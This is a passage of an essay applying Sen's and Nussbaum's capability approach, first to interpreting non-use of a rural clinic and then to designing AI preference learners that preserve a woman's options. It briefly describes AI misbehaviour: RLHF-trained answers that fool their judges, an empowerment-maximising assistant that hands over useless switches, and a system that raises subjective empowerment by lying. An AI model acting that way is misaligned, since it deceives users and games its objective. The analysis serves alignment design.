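Treating the answer "not necessary" as a declined option would have been a mistake, or at least premature. Around the time of the survey, the Indian government began paying women to give birth in health facilities. Ten years later, the share of births in facilities had risen from 39 to 79 per cent. The mothers in the later survey were mostly different women, and the payments may have changed their behaviour without changing their opinions. Still, such a large rise suggests that few families had a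 firm objection. "Not necessary" may have meant that a woman's mother and sisters had all given birth at home, or that the nearest facility was too poor to be worth the journey.

People may also give an answer that protects their pride. It is easier to say that you don't want a coat than that you can't pay for one. A wife whose husband forbids her to go out may not tell an interviewer so if he is sitting beside her.

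More specific questions help. The clinic's staff could ask, "The last time someone here had a fever for three days, what did you do?" and then, "What would have had to be different for you to come to us?" In answering the second question, people may mention obstacles they have stopped noticing. Staff should ask it in private, and preferably send someone other than the nurse people may be avoiding.

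### Asking people what they are able to do

Some questionnaires ask about capabilities directly. The ICECAP measures, which health economists in Britain developed to evaluate health and social care, are the best known. The version for adults, ICECAP-A, covers stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. For autonomy, people choose one of four statements, ranging from "I am able to be completely independent" to "I am unable to be at all independent".

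Five questions with four possible answers each give 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sets of answers. The developers used a survey of the British public to give each set a value from 0 (no capability) to 1 (full capability). A hospital can therefore compare patients' scores before and after treatment to see whether they feel able to do more, even if their symptoms are the same.

The economist Paul Anand and his colleagues tried to cover Nussbaum's whole list. According to the Glasgow Centre for Population Health (2008), they started with the British Household Panel Survey, found that it left gaps and wrote further questions, including whether people are able to meet friends or relatives socially and whether their health limits their daily activities compared with most people of their age. They ended up with more than 60 indicators and found that those from many areas of life were linked to how satisfied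 people were.

That finding suggests that the questions measure something people care about. It can't show that they measure capability, because Sen and Nussbaum distrust reports of satisfaction. A person who has adjusted to a narrow life may report both that she is satisfied and that she can do everything she wants.

Another problem is that the word "able" is ambiguous. A woman whose husband would hit her for going to the polling station could reasonably say that she is able to vote, because she is a citizen and can walk there, or that she isn't, because of her husband. The comparison with "most people of your age" is also risky. If everyone over sixty in a village has bad knees and no doctor, a man of sixty-five may truthfully answer that his health limits him no more than it limits others his age.

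The clinic could avoid some of this by asking about specific obstacles. "Could you go to the clinic tomorrow without asking anyone's permission?" is a better question than "Are you able to get health care?" The programme would learn more from a few questions like this, about permission, money, transport and how the staff would treat her, than from a general score. ICECAP is better suited to comparing services that affect many parts of people's lives.

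### Comparing people who face different obstacles

Another method compares groups instead of relying on people's accounts of their own options. Alkire quotes a rule from Ingrid Robeyns and Robert van der Veen that if groups differ systematically in what they achieve, we may conclude that their capabilities also differed, unless there are plausible reasons why they would choose differently.

In some cases we can even put a limit on how many people have the option. Suppose that 60 of every 100 sick people who live next to the clinic use it, but only 30 of every 100 in a village ten kilometres away do. Assume that people in both places would be equally inclined to use a clinic they could reach. At least 60 per cent of those with the option must then take it, since some people next door may also lack it. So *t* is at least 0.6, and in the distant village

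*c* = 0.3 / *t* ≤ 0.5.

At most half of the sick people there really had the option of going. The evaluator has learned this without asking them anything, though she still can't tell whether any particular villager had that option.

Nussbaum (2012) makes such a comparison to argue that income is a poor guide to what people can do. In Kerala, an Indian state that is not rich, 99 per cent of adolescent boys and girls could read, against 65 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women in India as a whole. The figures aren't quite comparable, because adolescents everywhere have had more schooling than their grandparents. Still, Kerala's success makes it hard to believe that half the women in India could have learned to read but chose not to.

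The method depends on the "plausible reasons" in the rule, and people disagree about what is plausible. Few Amish people vote because the Amish think voting is wrong, so their low turnout doesn't show that something is keeping them from the polls. But an official could use the same reasoning to excuse almost anything, for instance by saying that women in the distant village prefer not to see a doctor because they value modesty. Before accepting this, he should check whether women from that village who have moved next door to the clinic still avoid it. If they now use it, modesty wasn't the main reason they stayed away before.

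### Removing an obstacle and watching

The most convincing evidence comes from removing the suspected obstacle for some people but not others, as in the trials with cash. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues did this for vaccination in rural Udaipur, India, and published the results in the *British Medical Journal* in 2010. Vaccines there were free, but the nurses were often absent, so a mother could walk to a health centre and find it shut.

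The trial covered 134 villages. In some, the researchers ran a reliable monthly vaccination camp. In others, they ran the same camps and gave parents a kilogram of lentils at each visit, plus a set of metal plates when a child had received every vaccine. The remaining villages had only the usual service. Among children aged one to three, 6 per cent were fully vaccinated in villages with the usual service, 18 per cent in those with reliable camps and 39 per cent in those with camps and lentils.

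The rise from 6 to 18 per cent shows that the usual service had not given many families a real option, so superstition was at most part of the reason for the low rate. But most parents still didn't complete the course after the camps became reliable. Many of them probably had no strong objection, since parents who believed that vaccines were wicked would hardly have changed their minds for a kilogram of lentils. They may have been putting it off. The lentils may also have made up for some of the wages that parents lost by coming, in which case lost wages were still an obstacle even when the camps were reliable.

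Putting something off doesn't quite fit either category. A mother who keeps planning to go next month has the option and hasn't turned it down. It seems fair to offer her a reminder or a small gift, but not to fine her.

Trials like this are slow and expensive, and they test only the obstacles that somebody thought of. If attendance had stayed at 6 per cent, the researchers could not have concluded that parents were refusing, because the camps might have been on market day. A clinic without money for a trial can still try changes one at a time, such as opening in the evening for three months or waiving the fee in half the villages, and see who comes.

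### The women who did not want to read

People sometimes decline a class that is open to them, free and close by. Martha Chen's *A Quiet Revolution* (1983), a study of women in rural Bangladesh, describes a case that Nussbaum has used in several essays. Workers from BRAC, a Bangladeshi development organisation, offered village women adult literacy materials, convinced that learning to read would improve their lives. The women showed little interest because they could not see what reading would do for women who lived as they did.

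The workers helped to set up women's groups, instead of either accepting this and leaving or pressuring the women. In the groups, the workers and villagers talked about their lives, including work, money and what women could and couldn't do in the village. Over time, many of the women began to see uses for reading and decided they wanted to learn.

Nussbaum thinks the case shows why a planner can't simply go by people's initial preferences. If the workers had surveyed the women at the beginning and respected the result, they would have closed the programme. The women's later opinion seems a better guide, because by then they knew more about what literacy could do for them, they had talked it over with one another, and nobody had forced them into the classes.

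The women may instead have turned down the first course because it was bad. Fateh (2020) describes how BRAC's founder, Fazle Hasan Abed, designed its lessons using the ideas of the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, who taught adults to read by discussing the conditions they lived in. Abed toned down Freire's politics. *Rural Women's Perspectives of Non Formal Education Experiences* (2022) likewise attributes some Bangladeshi organisations' success in attracting rural women partly to classes that discuss dowry, divorce and oppression. If the new lessons were more useful, women could have joined them without any change in what they wanted.

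Both explanations are probably true. In LSE's *Q and A with Naila Kabeer on Renegotiating Patriarchy* (2024), the economist Kabeer says that the Bangladeshi women whose stories she collected acted partly from the need to survive, and that their aspirations changed as they saw new possibilities. A programme could separate the two explanations by offering the old course again to women who have been through the discussion groups and concluding that the course was the problem if they still don't want it.

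People's reasons for attending classes also matter. ActionAid UK's *Literacy, gender and Social agency*, a study of four adult education projects in Bangladesh and Uganda, examines why organisations offer classes and, separately, why women join them. A woman may attend for the company or in the hope of a loan. In that case we can infer little from her attendance about whether she wants to read, just as we couldn't infer much from her earlier absence about whether she could have attended.

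### Who decides that a refusal is suspect

The BRAC workers kept going because they thought literacy was good for the women. They would surely have given up sooner if the women had declined a chess club. Deneulin (2002), in *Perfectionism, Liberalism and Paternalism in Sen and Nussbaum's Capability Approach*, argues that policies based on the approach cannot avoid promoting one conception of the human good. The way staff interpret non-use supports her argument. They have to decide which refusals to investigate, and they investigate an empty clinic because they believe that health matters.

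Calling a preference adaptive requires the same judgement. Nearly all our preferences adjust to what is available, and we don't worry about a man who has lost interest in becoming an astronaut. Terlazzo (2014) argues in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* that Nussbaum's account of such preferences remains perfectionist, although the rest of her theory has moved towards neutrality between ways of life. In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum says that recognising adaptive preferences need not lead to unacceptable paternalism if governments aim at capabilities and not at actual functioning. This answers the charge of paternalism well, since the woman remains free to stay at home, but it doesn't answer Deneulin, because an official has still judged her reasons by a standard she may not share.

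The philosopher Serene Khader accepts that someone has to make this judgement and proposes making it with the people concerned. A review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out her definition. A preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, if it formed in conditions that don't favour flourishing, and if we believe the person might be persuaded to change it after examining it and living in better conditions. In her view, development workers should begin with only a vague and minimal idea of flourishing and work out the details with the people they want to help.

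Khader also describes three mistakes that outsiders make, and the clinic's staff could make all of them. They may treat someone's best choice among bad options as what she really wants. A woman who says she prefers the herbalist may prefer him only to a nurse who shouts at her. They may overlook a trade-off that circumstances have imposed. In Khader's example, a woman who values her health has unprotected sex with her husband despite the danger of HIV, because if she angered him she could lose his income and her physical safety. Finally, they may mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation, as when villagers rely on a skilled midwife whom the staff have never met.

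A wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong remedy. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* discusses a mother who can't feed her daughter and marries her to a financially secure man so that the girl will survive. The paper argues that forced trade-offs like this are not adaptive preferences. The reviewer of Khader's book similarly questions why we should call a preference adaptive when the only thing wrong is the set of options. This seems right. The mother needs food, and inviting her to a discussion group about her values would be insulting.

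Discussion has its own limits. Khader admits that some people may not prefer flourishing even after deliberating, and these are the hard cases for her theory. The participants are also unequal. If the organisation leading the discussion also hands out loans, women may say what they think its staff want to hear, and the staff may wrongly conclude that the women have changed their minds.

Deneulin and Khader both think that judgements about a good life are unavoidable, but Khader adds a way for the people concerned to correct those judgements. Her proposal depends on staff being willing to accept a refusal they disagree with. They can use their own view of what is good for people to decide which refusals to ask about. But if that view also leads them to keep asking until the woman says yes, they are promoting a functioning by wearing her down.

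### A checklist for the empty clinic

The order of these steps matters, because it makes no sense to examine people's preferences before checking that the door is open.

1. Find out how many people needed the service. An empty waiting room in a healthy month isn't a problem, so compare the number of patients with the number of people who were sick.
2. Visit without warning, as a patient would. Check whether the nurse is there, what she charges and how she speaks to poor people.
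3. Follow the journey back to the patient's home. Ask about transport, lost wages, childcare and whose permission she needs.
4. Ask what else she would lose by coming. If she would have to choose between treatment and her husband's support, she doesn't have the combination she needs.
5. Check that she knows what the clinic offers and believes it would treat her. One bad experience years ago may be enough to keep a whole family away.
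6. Compare her village with places that have fewer obstacles, and look for people who have moved between them.
7. Remove the likeliest obstacle for a while. If more people come, keep it out of the way. If nobody does, try the next one before concluding that people are refusing.
8. Talk to those who still stay away, in private or in a group they trust. Be ready to change the service as well as their opinion of it, and let them try it without committing themselves.
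9. Accept the refusal if she is an adult who knows what she is turning down, nobody will punish her for either choice, and she can come back later. Her reason doesn't have to be one that the staff would find convincing. The exceptions for adults still apply, including Claassen's for someone who is giving up a major capability involuntarily.

Few programmes can afford all nine steps for every person. The early steps are cheap and deal with the most common failures. The later ones are worth the expense when the loss would be serious or hard to reverse. Untreated tuberculosis justifies three home visits, especially as it also endangers the patient's neighbours, but a missed blood test for a healthy woman of thirty does not.

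Suppose a woman has been to the clinic and knows it would treat her bad back for free, but prefers the herbalist because he listens to her. The clinic's staff might learn something from him, but they should write "declined" in her record instead of "did not attend", and ask again only if her condition or the clinic's treatment changes.

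## How a preference learner could aim at a person's options

A *preference learner* is an AI system that infers what people want from their choices or statements and acts on the inference. It often has only a person's past choices to work from, whereas the staff of an empty clinic can visit a woman at home and ask why she stays away.

Suppose a district gives every woman a phone assistant that can fill in forms, pay bills, and buy and sell things for her. One woman, a farmer, has a bus pass that would get her to the college, but she has never used it. The assistant could sell the pass to buy her better seed. If it aims at her functionings, it only has to predict what she will do with the pass. If it aims at her capabilities, it also has to give some weight to what she could do with the pass, and the assistant's designers have to decide how much weight.

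### Inferring a reward from choices

Engineers often describe what an AI system should pursue with a *reward function*, which gives each outcome a number. People find it hard to write down such numbers for their own lives, so researchers developed *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from behaviour. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that it assumes people act in the best way, or nearly the best way, to get what they value. A common version allows for mistakes. It assumes that a person chooses action *a* with a probability proportional to

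e^(*β* · *u*(*a*)),

where *u*(*a*) is the action's value to her and *β* measures how reliably she picks the better action. If *β* is large, she nearly always takes the best one. If *β* is zero, she chooses at random and her choices reveal nothing. The algorithm looks for the values that make her actual choices most likely, and the system then acts to get her as much reward as it can.

Chatbots usually learn from people's judgements of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) points out that an unhelpful answer can fool the people who judge it, and that this training gives a model little reason to stay uncertain about what a user wants, or to ask.

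Once an assistant has settled on its values, it judges a set of options by the best one, as economists usually do. Suppose it infers that the woman values farming at 10 and studying at 4, and that better seed would raise the value of farming by 1. Selling the pass gives her 11 instead of 10, so the assistant sells it. It ignores the lost chance to study because she wasn't going to take it.

The assistant will make the same sale if she stopped thinking about college when she was twelve because no girl she knew had ever gone. Its designers could try to correct for this by setting *β* low, so that her choices count for little, and starting from their own beliefs about what women like her would want. But then those beliefs determine what the assistant does. If its designers are sure that everyone is better off with a diploma, it might sell her plough and enrol her in college.

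### Staying unsure what she wants

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose making the system's uncertainty part of the problem it solves. In what researchers now call an *assistance game*, a person and an AI system act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter, *θ*, that describes what the person wants. She knows *θ*, but the system starts with only a probability for each possible value. Because the system is rewarded according to her actual reward and not its own estimate, it benefits from learning more about *θ*.

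She also has a reason to teach it. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible never shows the robot where the spare coffee is, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that she may do better to work less efficiently and explain. They prove that acting as though the robot weren't there is not always the best policy.

Uncertainty gives unchosen options the kind of value that Kreps described. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a probability of 0.2 that the woman will come to prefer studying, in which case she would value it at 12 and farming at 5. As in the example of the college, being able to farm or study is then worth 10.4. If the assistant sells the pass and buys seed, her prospects are worth

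0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 6 = 10.

*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) describes the general case, in which a system that expects to learn more should get what reward it can now while preserving its ability to pursue any of the rewards that may turn out to be right. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) studies a simple case, in which the person reveals everything she wants at some later moment and the system learns nothing before then.

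However, this protection fails when *p*, the probability that she will prefer studying, is low. Keeping the pass is worth 10 + 2*p* and selling it is worth 11 − 5*p*, so the assistant keeps the pass only if *p* is greater than 1/7, or about 0.14. In a district where no woman has been to college, *p* estimated from a survey might be 0.02, and the assistant would sell the pass.

Learning can also remove the protection. Suppose she turns down a free trial class. If women who prefer farming would turn it down nine times in ten, and women who prefer studying four times in ten, the assistant should lower *p* to

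(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.1,

which is low enough for it to sell the pass. But if the class was on market day, both kinds of women would have stayed away about equally often. Her refusal would then be no evidence of what she wants, and *p* should stay at 0.2. The assistant can get this right only if its model of her behaviour includes market day. It has the same difficulty as the clinic's staff in telling a declined option from a missing one, and it may act on its answer within seconds.

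Laidlaw and colleagues agree that assistance games need an accurate model of how people behave and a starting probability for each possible goal. They have raised the number of possible goals from fewer than 20 in earlier work to more than 10^400, with an assistant that helps people build houses in the computer game Minecraft. They drew the goals from a collection of house designs. Nobody has a comparable collection of the lives that women in the district might want, and one compiled from their neighbours' lives would leave out any that no neighbour has had the chance to lead.

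Even a good assistance game gives options no value of their own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat *θ* as fixed, so the assistant's uncertainty tends to shrink as it learns, and the value of unchosen options shrinks with it. Once the assistant can learn nothing more, it acts on its average estimate of *θ*. In their example, a robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each for someone who values a paperclip at *θ* and a staple at 1 − *θ*. Fifty of each is worth 50 to her whatever *θ* is. If the robot's average estimate is 0.6, it makes 90 paperclips however unsure it is, because their expected value is 54.

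An assistance game therefore has the same gap as Kreps's model, because the assistant assigns no value to an Amish farmer's right to vote once it is sure that he will never vote.

### Measuring what she can make happen

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed *empowerment*, a measure of how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. Computing it doesn't require knowing what the person wants. The formula comes from information theory, where it measures how much information a channel such as a telephone line can carry. Here the actions are the messages sent and the later states of the world are the messages received.

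The *mutual information* between her action *A* and the later state *S*′, written *I*(*A*; *S*′), is the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. Empowerment in the present state *s* is the largest value this can take, over all the probabilities *p*(*a*) with which she might choose her actions:

𝔈(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*), taken over every *p*(*a*).

Engineers call this maximum the *channel capacity*. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the two extreme cases. If her actions make no difference, she has 0 bits, and if she can reliably bring about any of *N* distinguishable states, she has log₂ *N* bits. A two-position switch gives her 1 bit if it always works, but about 0.53 if it does the opposite of what she wants one time in ten.

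The maximum describes what she could do and doesn't predict what she will do. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, notes that even an agent that pursues empowerment doesn't choose its actions with the probabilities that achieve the maximum. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) adds that influence counts only if the agent can observe its effects.

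Researchers first used the measure to motivate robots and simulated creatures, and some later suggested that an AI system should raise a person's empowerment instead of its own. Such a system would protect the woman's bus pass. Losing the pass would reduce her empowerment from 1 bit (she can farm or study) to 0 (she can only farm), even if she has never thought of studying.

But when every option is reliable, empowerment is just the logarithm of the number of options, so it has the faults of Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule. A woman who can farm or take any of three quarry jobs has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment, twice as many as a woman who can farm or study.

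Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show how badly this can go. They imagine a person who might have any of four goals and has three turns in which to act. An assistant can give her one of two control panels:

- *Seven switches that have nothing to do with her goals.* On each turn she can flip any one of them or do nothing, so she has 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits.
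- *A button for each goal.* She can achieve any of the four goals on any of the three turns, or none at all, so she has 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible histories, or about 3.70 bits.

An assistant that maximises empowerment gives her the useless switches. Adding more switches or turns can make its preference for them arbitrarily strong. Swapping the labels on the buttons doesn't change the channel capacity, even though a person who doesn't know about the swap will keep getting the wrong thing.

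*Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes *objective* empowerment, the control that someone could have in principle, from *subjective* empowerment, the control she believes she has, and a preference learner could aim at either. Nussbaum's Vasanti, who didn't know she had a right to protection from her husband, might have gained objective but not subjective empowerment from a nearby police station. Telling her about her rights would have helped to close the gap. However, a system that aimed only at subjective empowerment could also succeed by falsely telling her that the police would help.

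### Measuring which goals she could reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, want a measure of power that refers to goals but doesn't require the AI system to guess which goals a person has. They cite Sen and describe the capability approach as their inspiration. In their theory, a goal is a set of states of the world in which the person would have what she wanted. The system considers a wide range of possible goals and estimates how likely she would be to attain each one if she pursued it.

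The answer for goal *g* in state *s* is her *goal-attainment capability*, *C*(*s*, *g*). It equals 1 if she has already attained the goal, and 0 if the story ends without her attaining it. Otherwise,

*C*(*s*, *g*) = *γ* × the expected value of *C*(*s*′, *g*),

where *s*′ is the next state and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that reduces the value of goals that take longer. If *γ* is 0.9, a goal that she is certain to reach in three steps has a capability of 0.9³ = 0.729.

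The expected value depends on how she would act if she had the goal, how other people would act and what the AI system would do. The model of her behaviour can include mistakes, missing information and social customs. The expected value therefore comes close to Nussbaum's combined capability. If the woman can't read a bus timetable, her capability for studying is low even with the pass, so an assistant could raise it by explaining the timetable.

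Heitzig and Potham then combine her capabilities for all the goals into one number, her *individual power*:

*I*(*s*) = log₂ Σ *C*(*s*, *g*)^*ζ*, summed over all possible goals *g*.

They derive the formula from axioms, much as Pattanaik and Xu derived their counting rule:

1. *Neutrality.* The labels on the goals don't matter, only how attainable they are.
2. *Monotonicity.* Power changes smoothly with each capability, and rises when any of them rises.
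3. *Independence.* If a goal is equally attainable in two situations, it doesn't affect which of them gives her more power.
4. *Unreachable goals.* Adding a goal that she can't reach changes nothing.
5. *Reliability.* Making a likely goal likelier, at the expense of an unlikely one, increases her power.
6. *Delay.* Delaying every goal equally doesn't change which situation gives her more power.
7. *Additivity.* If her life has two parts that don't affect each other, her total power is the sum of her power in each.

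Together, independence and the two axioms before it mean that power must depend on a sum with one term for each goal. The delay axiom makes each term a power of *C*, and the reliability axiom requires the exponent, *ζ*, to be greater than 1. Additivity then requires power to be a logarithm of the sum, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition and the numbers of goals in separate parts of her life multiply. For example, two goals in one part and three in another make six combinations.

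Heitzig and Potham recommend *ζ* = 2, mainly for symmetry. Someone who can reliably choose any of *k* outcomes scores log₂ *k* bits. If chance decides between the outcomes and she has no influence, she scores (1 − *ζ*) log₂ *k*, which is −log₂ *k* when *ζ* is 2. This symmetry isn't a moral reason for penalising unreliable options by that amount.

The penalty for uncertainty is large. If a woman can attain either of two goals for certain, she has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. If she has a 0.6 chance of attaining whichever of three goals she pursues, she has log₂(3 × 0.36) = 0.11 bits. Both figures leave out the goal of staying in her present state, which Heitzig and Potham always count as attained. Including it gives 1.58 and 1.06 bits. An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), compares choosing between two certain outcomes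 with choosing between two coin tosses. With *ζ* = 2, the tosses give her four outcomes with a chance of one half each, which is log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

Unlike an assistance game, the formula counts the Amish farmer's ability to vote in full, however sure everyone is that he won't use it, and counts the woman's ability to study even if she has never wanted to. It also improves on channel capacity, because seven useless switches add nothing unless someone has included their positions among the possible goals.

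That condition is the formula's main weakness. The neutrality axiom treats all goals alike, so including the quarry jobs among the goals gives the quarry 2 bits and the college 1, the same as channel capacity. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that splitting some goals more finely than others can distort the result. They suggest treating every state in the system's model of the world as a possible goal, but then whoever builds the model decides how finely goals are split. If the model records that a woman is at college but not which subject she studies, a choice of twenty subjects adds nothing to her power.

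Some goals shouldn't count at all. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, observe that the capability to become a hitman does nothing for human flourishing. Heitzig and Potham's system would count that goal, but it would also count the power that the hitman's victims lost. This is a reasonable answer in the hitman's case, but it doesn't help with Nussbaum's example of whistling "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on one's head, which harms nobody. The system would count being able to do that as adding as much to a person's power as being able to see a doctor.

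Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise in which the system gives each goal a weight and changes the weights as it learns what the person wants. Whistling upside down would soon count for very little, but so would studying if the woman never mentions it. The designers could limit this by setting a minimum weight for some goals, but then they would need a list of the goals that deserve one.

### Protecting the person with the least power

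A public service has to weigh one person's options against another's. Heitzig and Potham combine the power of everyone affected into a single figure:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξ* · *I*), summed over all the people,

where *ξ* is a positive number that sets how strongly the formula favours people with little power. Two of their axioms do most of the work here. Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one, without reversing their positions, must increase the total, and adding an all-powerful person must leave it unchanged.

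Suppose two women have 1 bit each and *ξ* is 1. The sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so *P* is 0. If an assistant takes away one woman's only choice and gives the other 1,024 certain goals, or 10 bits, the sum rises slightly above 1 and *P* falls slightly below 0. No gain for the second woman, however large, can make up for the first woman's loss. In general, when everyone affected starts with 1 bit, reducing one person to 0 bits can never be worthwhile if at most 2^*ξ* − 1 others gain.

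With *ξ* = 1, that protection holds against any gain to one other person, but gains to two others can outweigh her loss. If three women have two certain goals each, the sum is 1.5. If one loses her choice and the others go from two goals to five, the sum falls to 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, so *P* rises and the change counts as an improvement. To protect each woman in a district of a thousand from the combined gains of all the others, the designers would have to set *ξ* at about 10. The system would then give almost all its weight to the people with the fewest options.

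Nussbaum would object to the trade even with a high *ξ* if it left anyone below the threshold. She would also object to the way the formula treats a single person, because a woman's individual power rises if she loses the ability to vote and gains two more brands of soap to choose from.

Heitzig and Potham finally combine *P* over time and over uncertain futures into *long-term power*:

*L* = −log₂ E[(Σ *γ*ᵣ^*t* · 2^(−*η* · *P*ₜ))^*ρ*],

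where E is the expected value, *P*ₜ is the figure for time *t*, and *γ*ᵣ is a number below 1 that gives less weight to later times. A larger *η* makes a bad year harder to offset with good ones, and a larger *ρ* makes the system more cautious about risky plans. The system chooses actions with a high *L* more often than others, but doesn't always take the highest. Heitzig and Potham leave this slack because they expect the formula to miss some important aspects of power.

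### Protecting a list of basic freedoms

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, stay closer to Nussbaum. They define three sets of combinations of functionings:

- *Q* contains every combination that she could achieve, which is Sen's capability set.
- *Q*\* contains the combinations in *Q* that put her at or above a minimum level of every basic capability. London and Heidari use Nussbaum's ten capabilities as their example.
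- *M* contains the best combinations by her own standards. A combination belongs to *M* if nothing else in *Q* serves all her aims at least as well and one of them better.

They then set two conditions for any permissible use of an AI system. The system must not leave *Q*\* empty, so she must still have some way to live above every minimum. And for each combination in *M*, she must afterwards have a combination that serves each of her aims at least as well.

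Suppose the woman with the bus pass has two aims, income and learning. Farming scores 10 for income and 0 for learning, while studying scores 4 and 9. Neither is better on both, so both belong to *M*. If the assistant sells the pass, farming's income score rises to 11, but none of her remaining options scores as high as 9 for learning. The sale therefore violates the second condition, even if she is very likely to go on farming. If income were her only aim, the sale would meet the condition, because 11 is more than 10.

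The sale might still fail the first condition. If she can't read, and the bus is her only way to get to a literacy class, losing the pass could leave her unable to reach the minimum level of education. This would rule out the sale even if she had no interest in learning.

London and Heidari also address the quarry and soap examples. They call a benefit *weak* if it adds something to *Q* without improving *Q*\* or *M*. Their example is a smart speaker that plays music without the user having to reach for a phone, which for many people makes no difference to how their lives go. A *meaningful* benefit has to improve a person's basic capabilities or help her pursue her own aims. By this standard, three quarry jobs that she would never want are not a meaningful benefit.

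Of the alternatives, this theory seems to give the best account of what options are for, but it requires the most from designers. They need a list of basic capabilities, a minimum for each and a way to tell whether a particular life meets it. Heitzig and Potham object that the list is difficult to compile and that an AI system would have to understand a great deal about what things mean to people in order to use it. The system would also have to identify a person's aims. London and Heidari mean well-informed and considered aims, not passing wishes, which in principle allows for adaptive preferences. In practice, watching a woman farm for a year gives an assistant very little evidence of what she would want if she were well informed.

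London and Heidari intend their conditions to give ethicists and engineers a common vocabulary for designing a system. They do not currently intend anyone to automate the conditions, and they expect serious ethical and technical problems if someone tries. Ratti and Graves similarly want auditors of medical AI tools to ask which central capabilities a tool affects and which conversion factors it depends on. For example, an auditor could ask whether the women who most need the phone assistant have a signal at home.

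### Options as a floor

The assistant doesn't have to maximise options in order to protect them. It could do what the woman asks, such as finding cheap seed, as long as it doesn't reduce her options below some level. London and Heidari's conditions work in this way. Heitzig and Potham also suggest a version in which a system may take an action only if

E[−2^(−*L*(*s*′))] ≥ −2^(−*η* · *P*(*s*)) / (1 − *γ*ᵣ).

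The left-hand side is the expected value after the action, and the right-hand side is the value of keeping everyone's combined power at its present level forever. Within that limit, the system could use an assistance game to help whoever gives it instructions.

A floor on a person's options makes errors in the measure less dangerous. An assistant that maximises the number of things a person can control has a reason to fill their house with useless switches, but not if it only has to avoid reducing that number. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare several such measures and don't claim that any of them is a safe objective by itself. They propose estimating one from records of how people use a system, but only to monitor the system, because rewarding the system for a good score would corrupt the score. A floor also suits people who want help with farming and don't want to keep hearing about new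 careers.

Deciding where to put the floor is harder. If it is a number of bits, the assistant could sell the bus pass, find the woman a job breaking stones and still meet the floor, because she would still have two options. A floor made of particular options, such as being able to reach a school and a clinic, would prevent that. Heitzig and Potham's version also applies to everyone's combined power, so one woman can lose much of hers if enough others gain. Their floor may also be impossible to meet. In a drought, everything the assistant could do might leave people with fewer options than they have now.

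A rule that only keeps people's options from falling below their present level does nothing for those who have almost no options to lose. A programme that follows Nussbaum would need a second rule for them, under which the system adds options until they reach the threshold and could then go back to doing what they ask.

The floor should also limit what the assistant does on its own initiative or on someone else's orders, but usually not what the woman herself asks for. The assistant should refuse if her husband tells it to sell the pass. But if she knows what the pass is for and wants to sell it, refusing would oblige her to keep something that was meant to be optional.

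### Whose goals count

Somebody has to decide which goals matter in each of these designs, including those said to work without knowing what people want. The last column of the table shows what each design would do with the pass if the woman is certain to go on farming, her only options are farming and studying, and her only aim is income.

| Design | Goals that count | What the designers have to supply | Her bus pass |
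|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred reward | Those her choices suggest | A model of how choices reflect wants | Sell |
| Assistance game | Those she may turn out to have | The same model, and a probability for each goal | Sell once it is sure |
| Channel capacity | None, only distinguishable results | A description of the possible states | Keep |
| Heitzig and Potham | All goals in the set, equally | The set, and a model of how she would pursue each goal | Keep |
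| London and Heidari | Basic capabilities and her considered aims | A list, minimum levels and her aims | Sell unless she would fall below a minimum |

Sen would want the people affected to take part in these decisions, and the list in London and Heidari's design is the easiest of them to discuss in public. Villagers can argue about whether the list should include being able to reach a secondary school. They would find it much harder to argue about how finely a computer model divides up the states of the world, although that choice may affect them just as much.

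### Children and irreversible acts

London and Heidari limit their model to adults who are competent to decide for themselves, so it doesn't apply to the woman's seven-year-old daughter. Heitzig and Potham's formula does apply to her, and it can support compulsory schooling. Suppose the formula is applied to the girl alone, with *ξ*, *η* and *ρ* all equal to 1. A year of compulsory lessons would leave her with 0 bits that year and 2 bits in every later year, while without them she would have 1 bit throughout. The lessons then lower the formula's value by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in the first year and raise it by 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 in each later year. If later years count for nearly as much as the present one, three of them are enough to justify the lessons.

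But the same sum also justifies compelling her mother, because an adult who can't read would also gain options in later years from a year of compulsory lessons. The formula has no term for the mother's ability to judge for herself. It accounts for the need for practice but leaves out children's immaturity. In Sen's terms, it measures the opportunity aspect of freedom but not the process aspect. The designers would have to add a separate rule about whom the system may overrule.

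Irreversible acts are easier to handle, because any system that gives weight to future options has a reason to hesitate before destroying them. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* recommends that a system go ahead with plans that have large effects, but pause to find out more about what people want when it is about to destroy the value of keeping options open. If the woman tells her assistant to sell her land, it could check that the message came from her and ask her to confirm it the next day. If it doesn't interfere further once she has confirmed, this is only soft paternalism.

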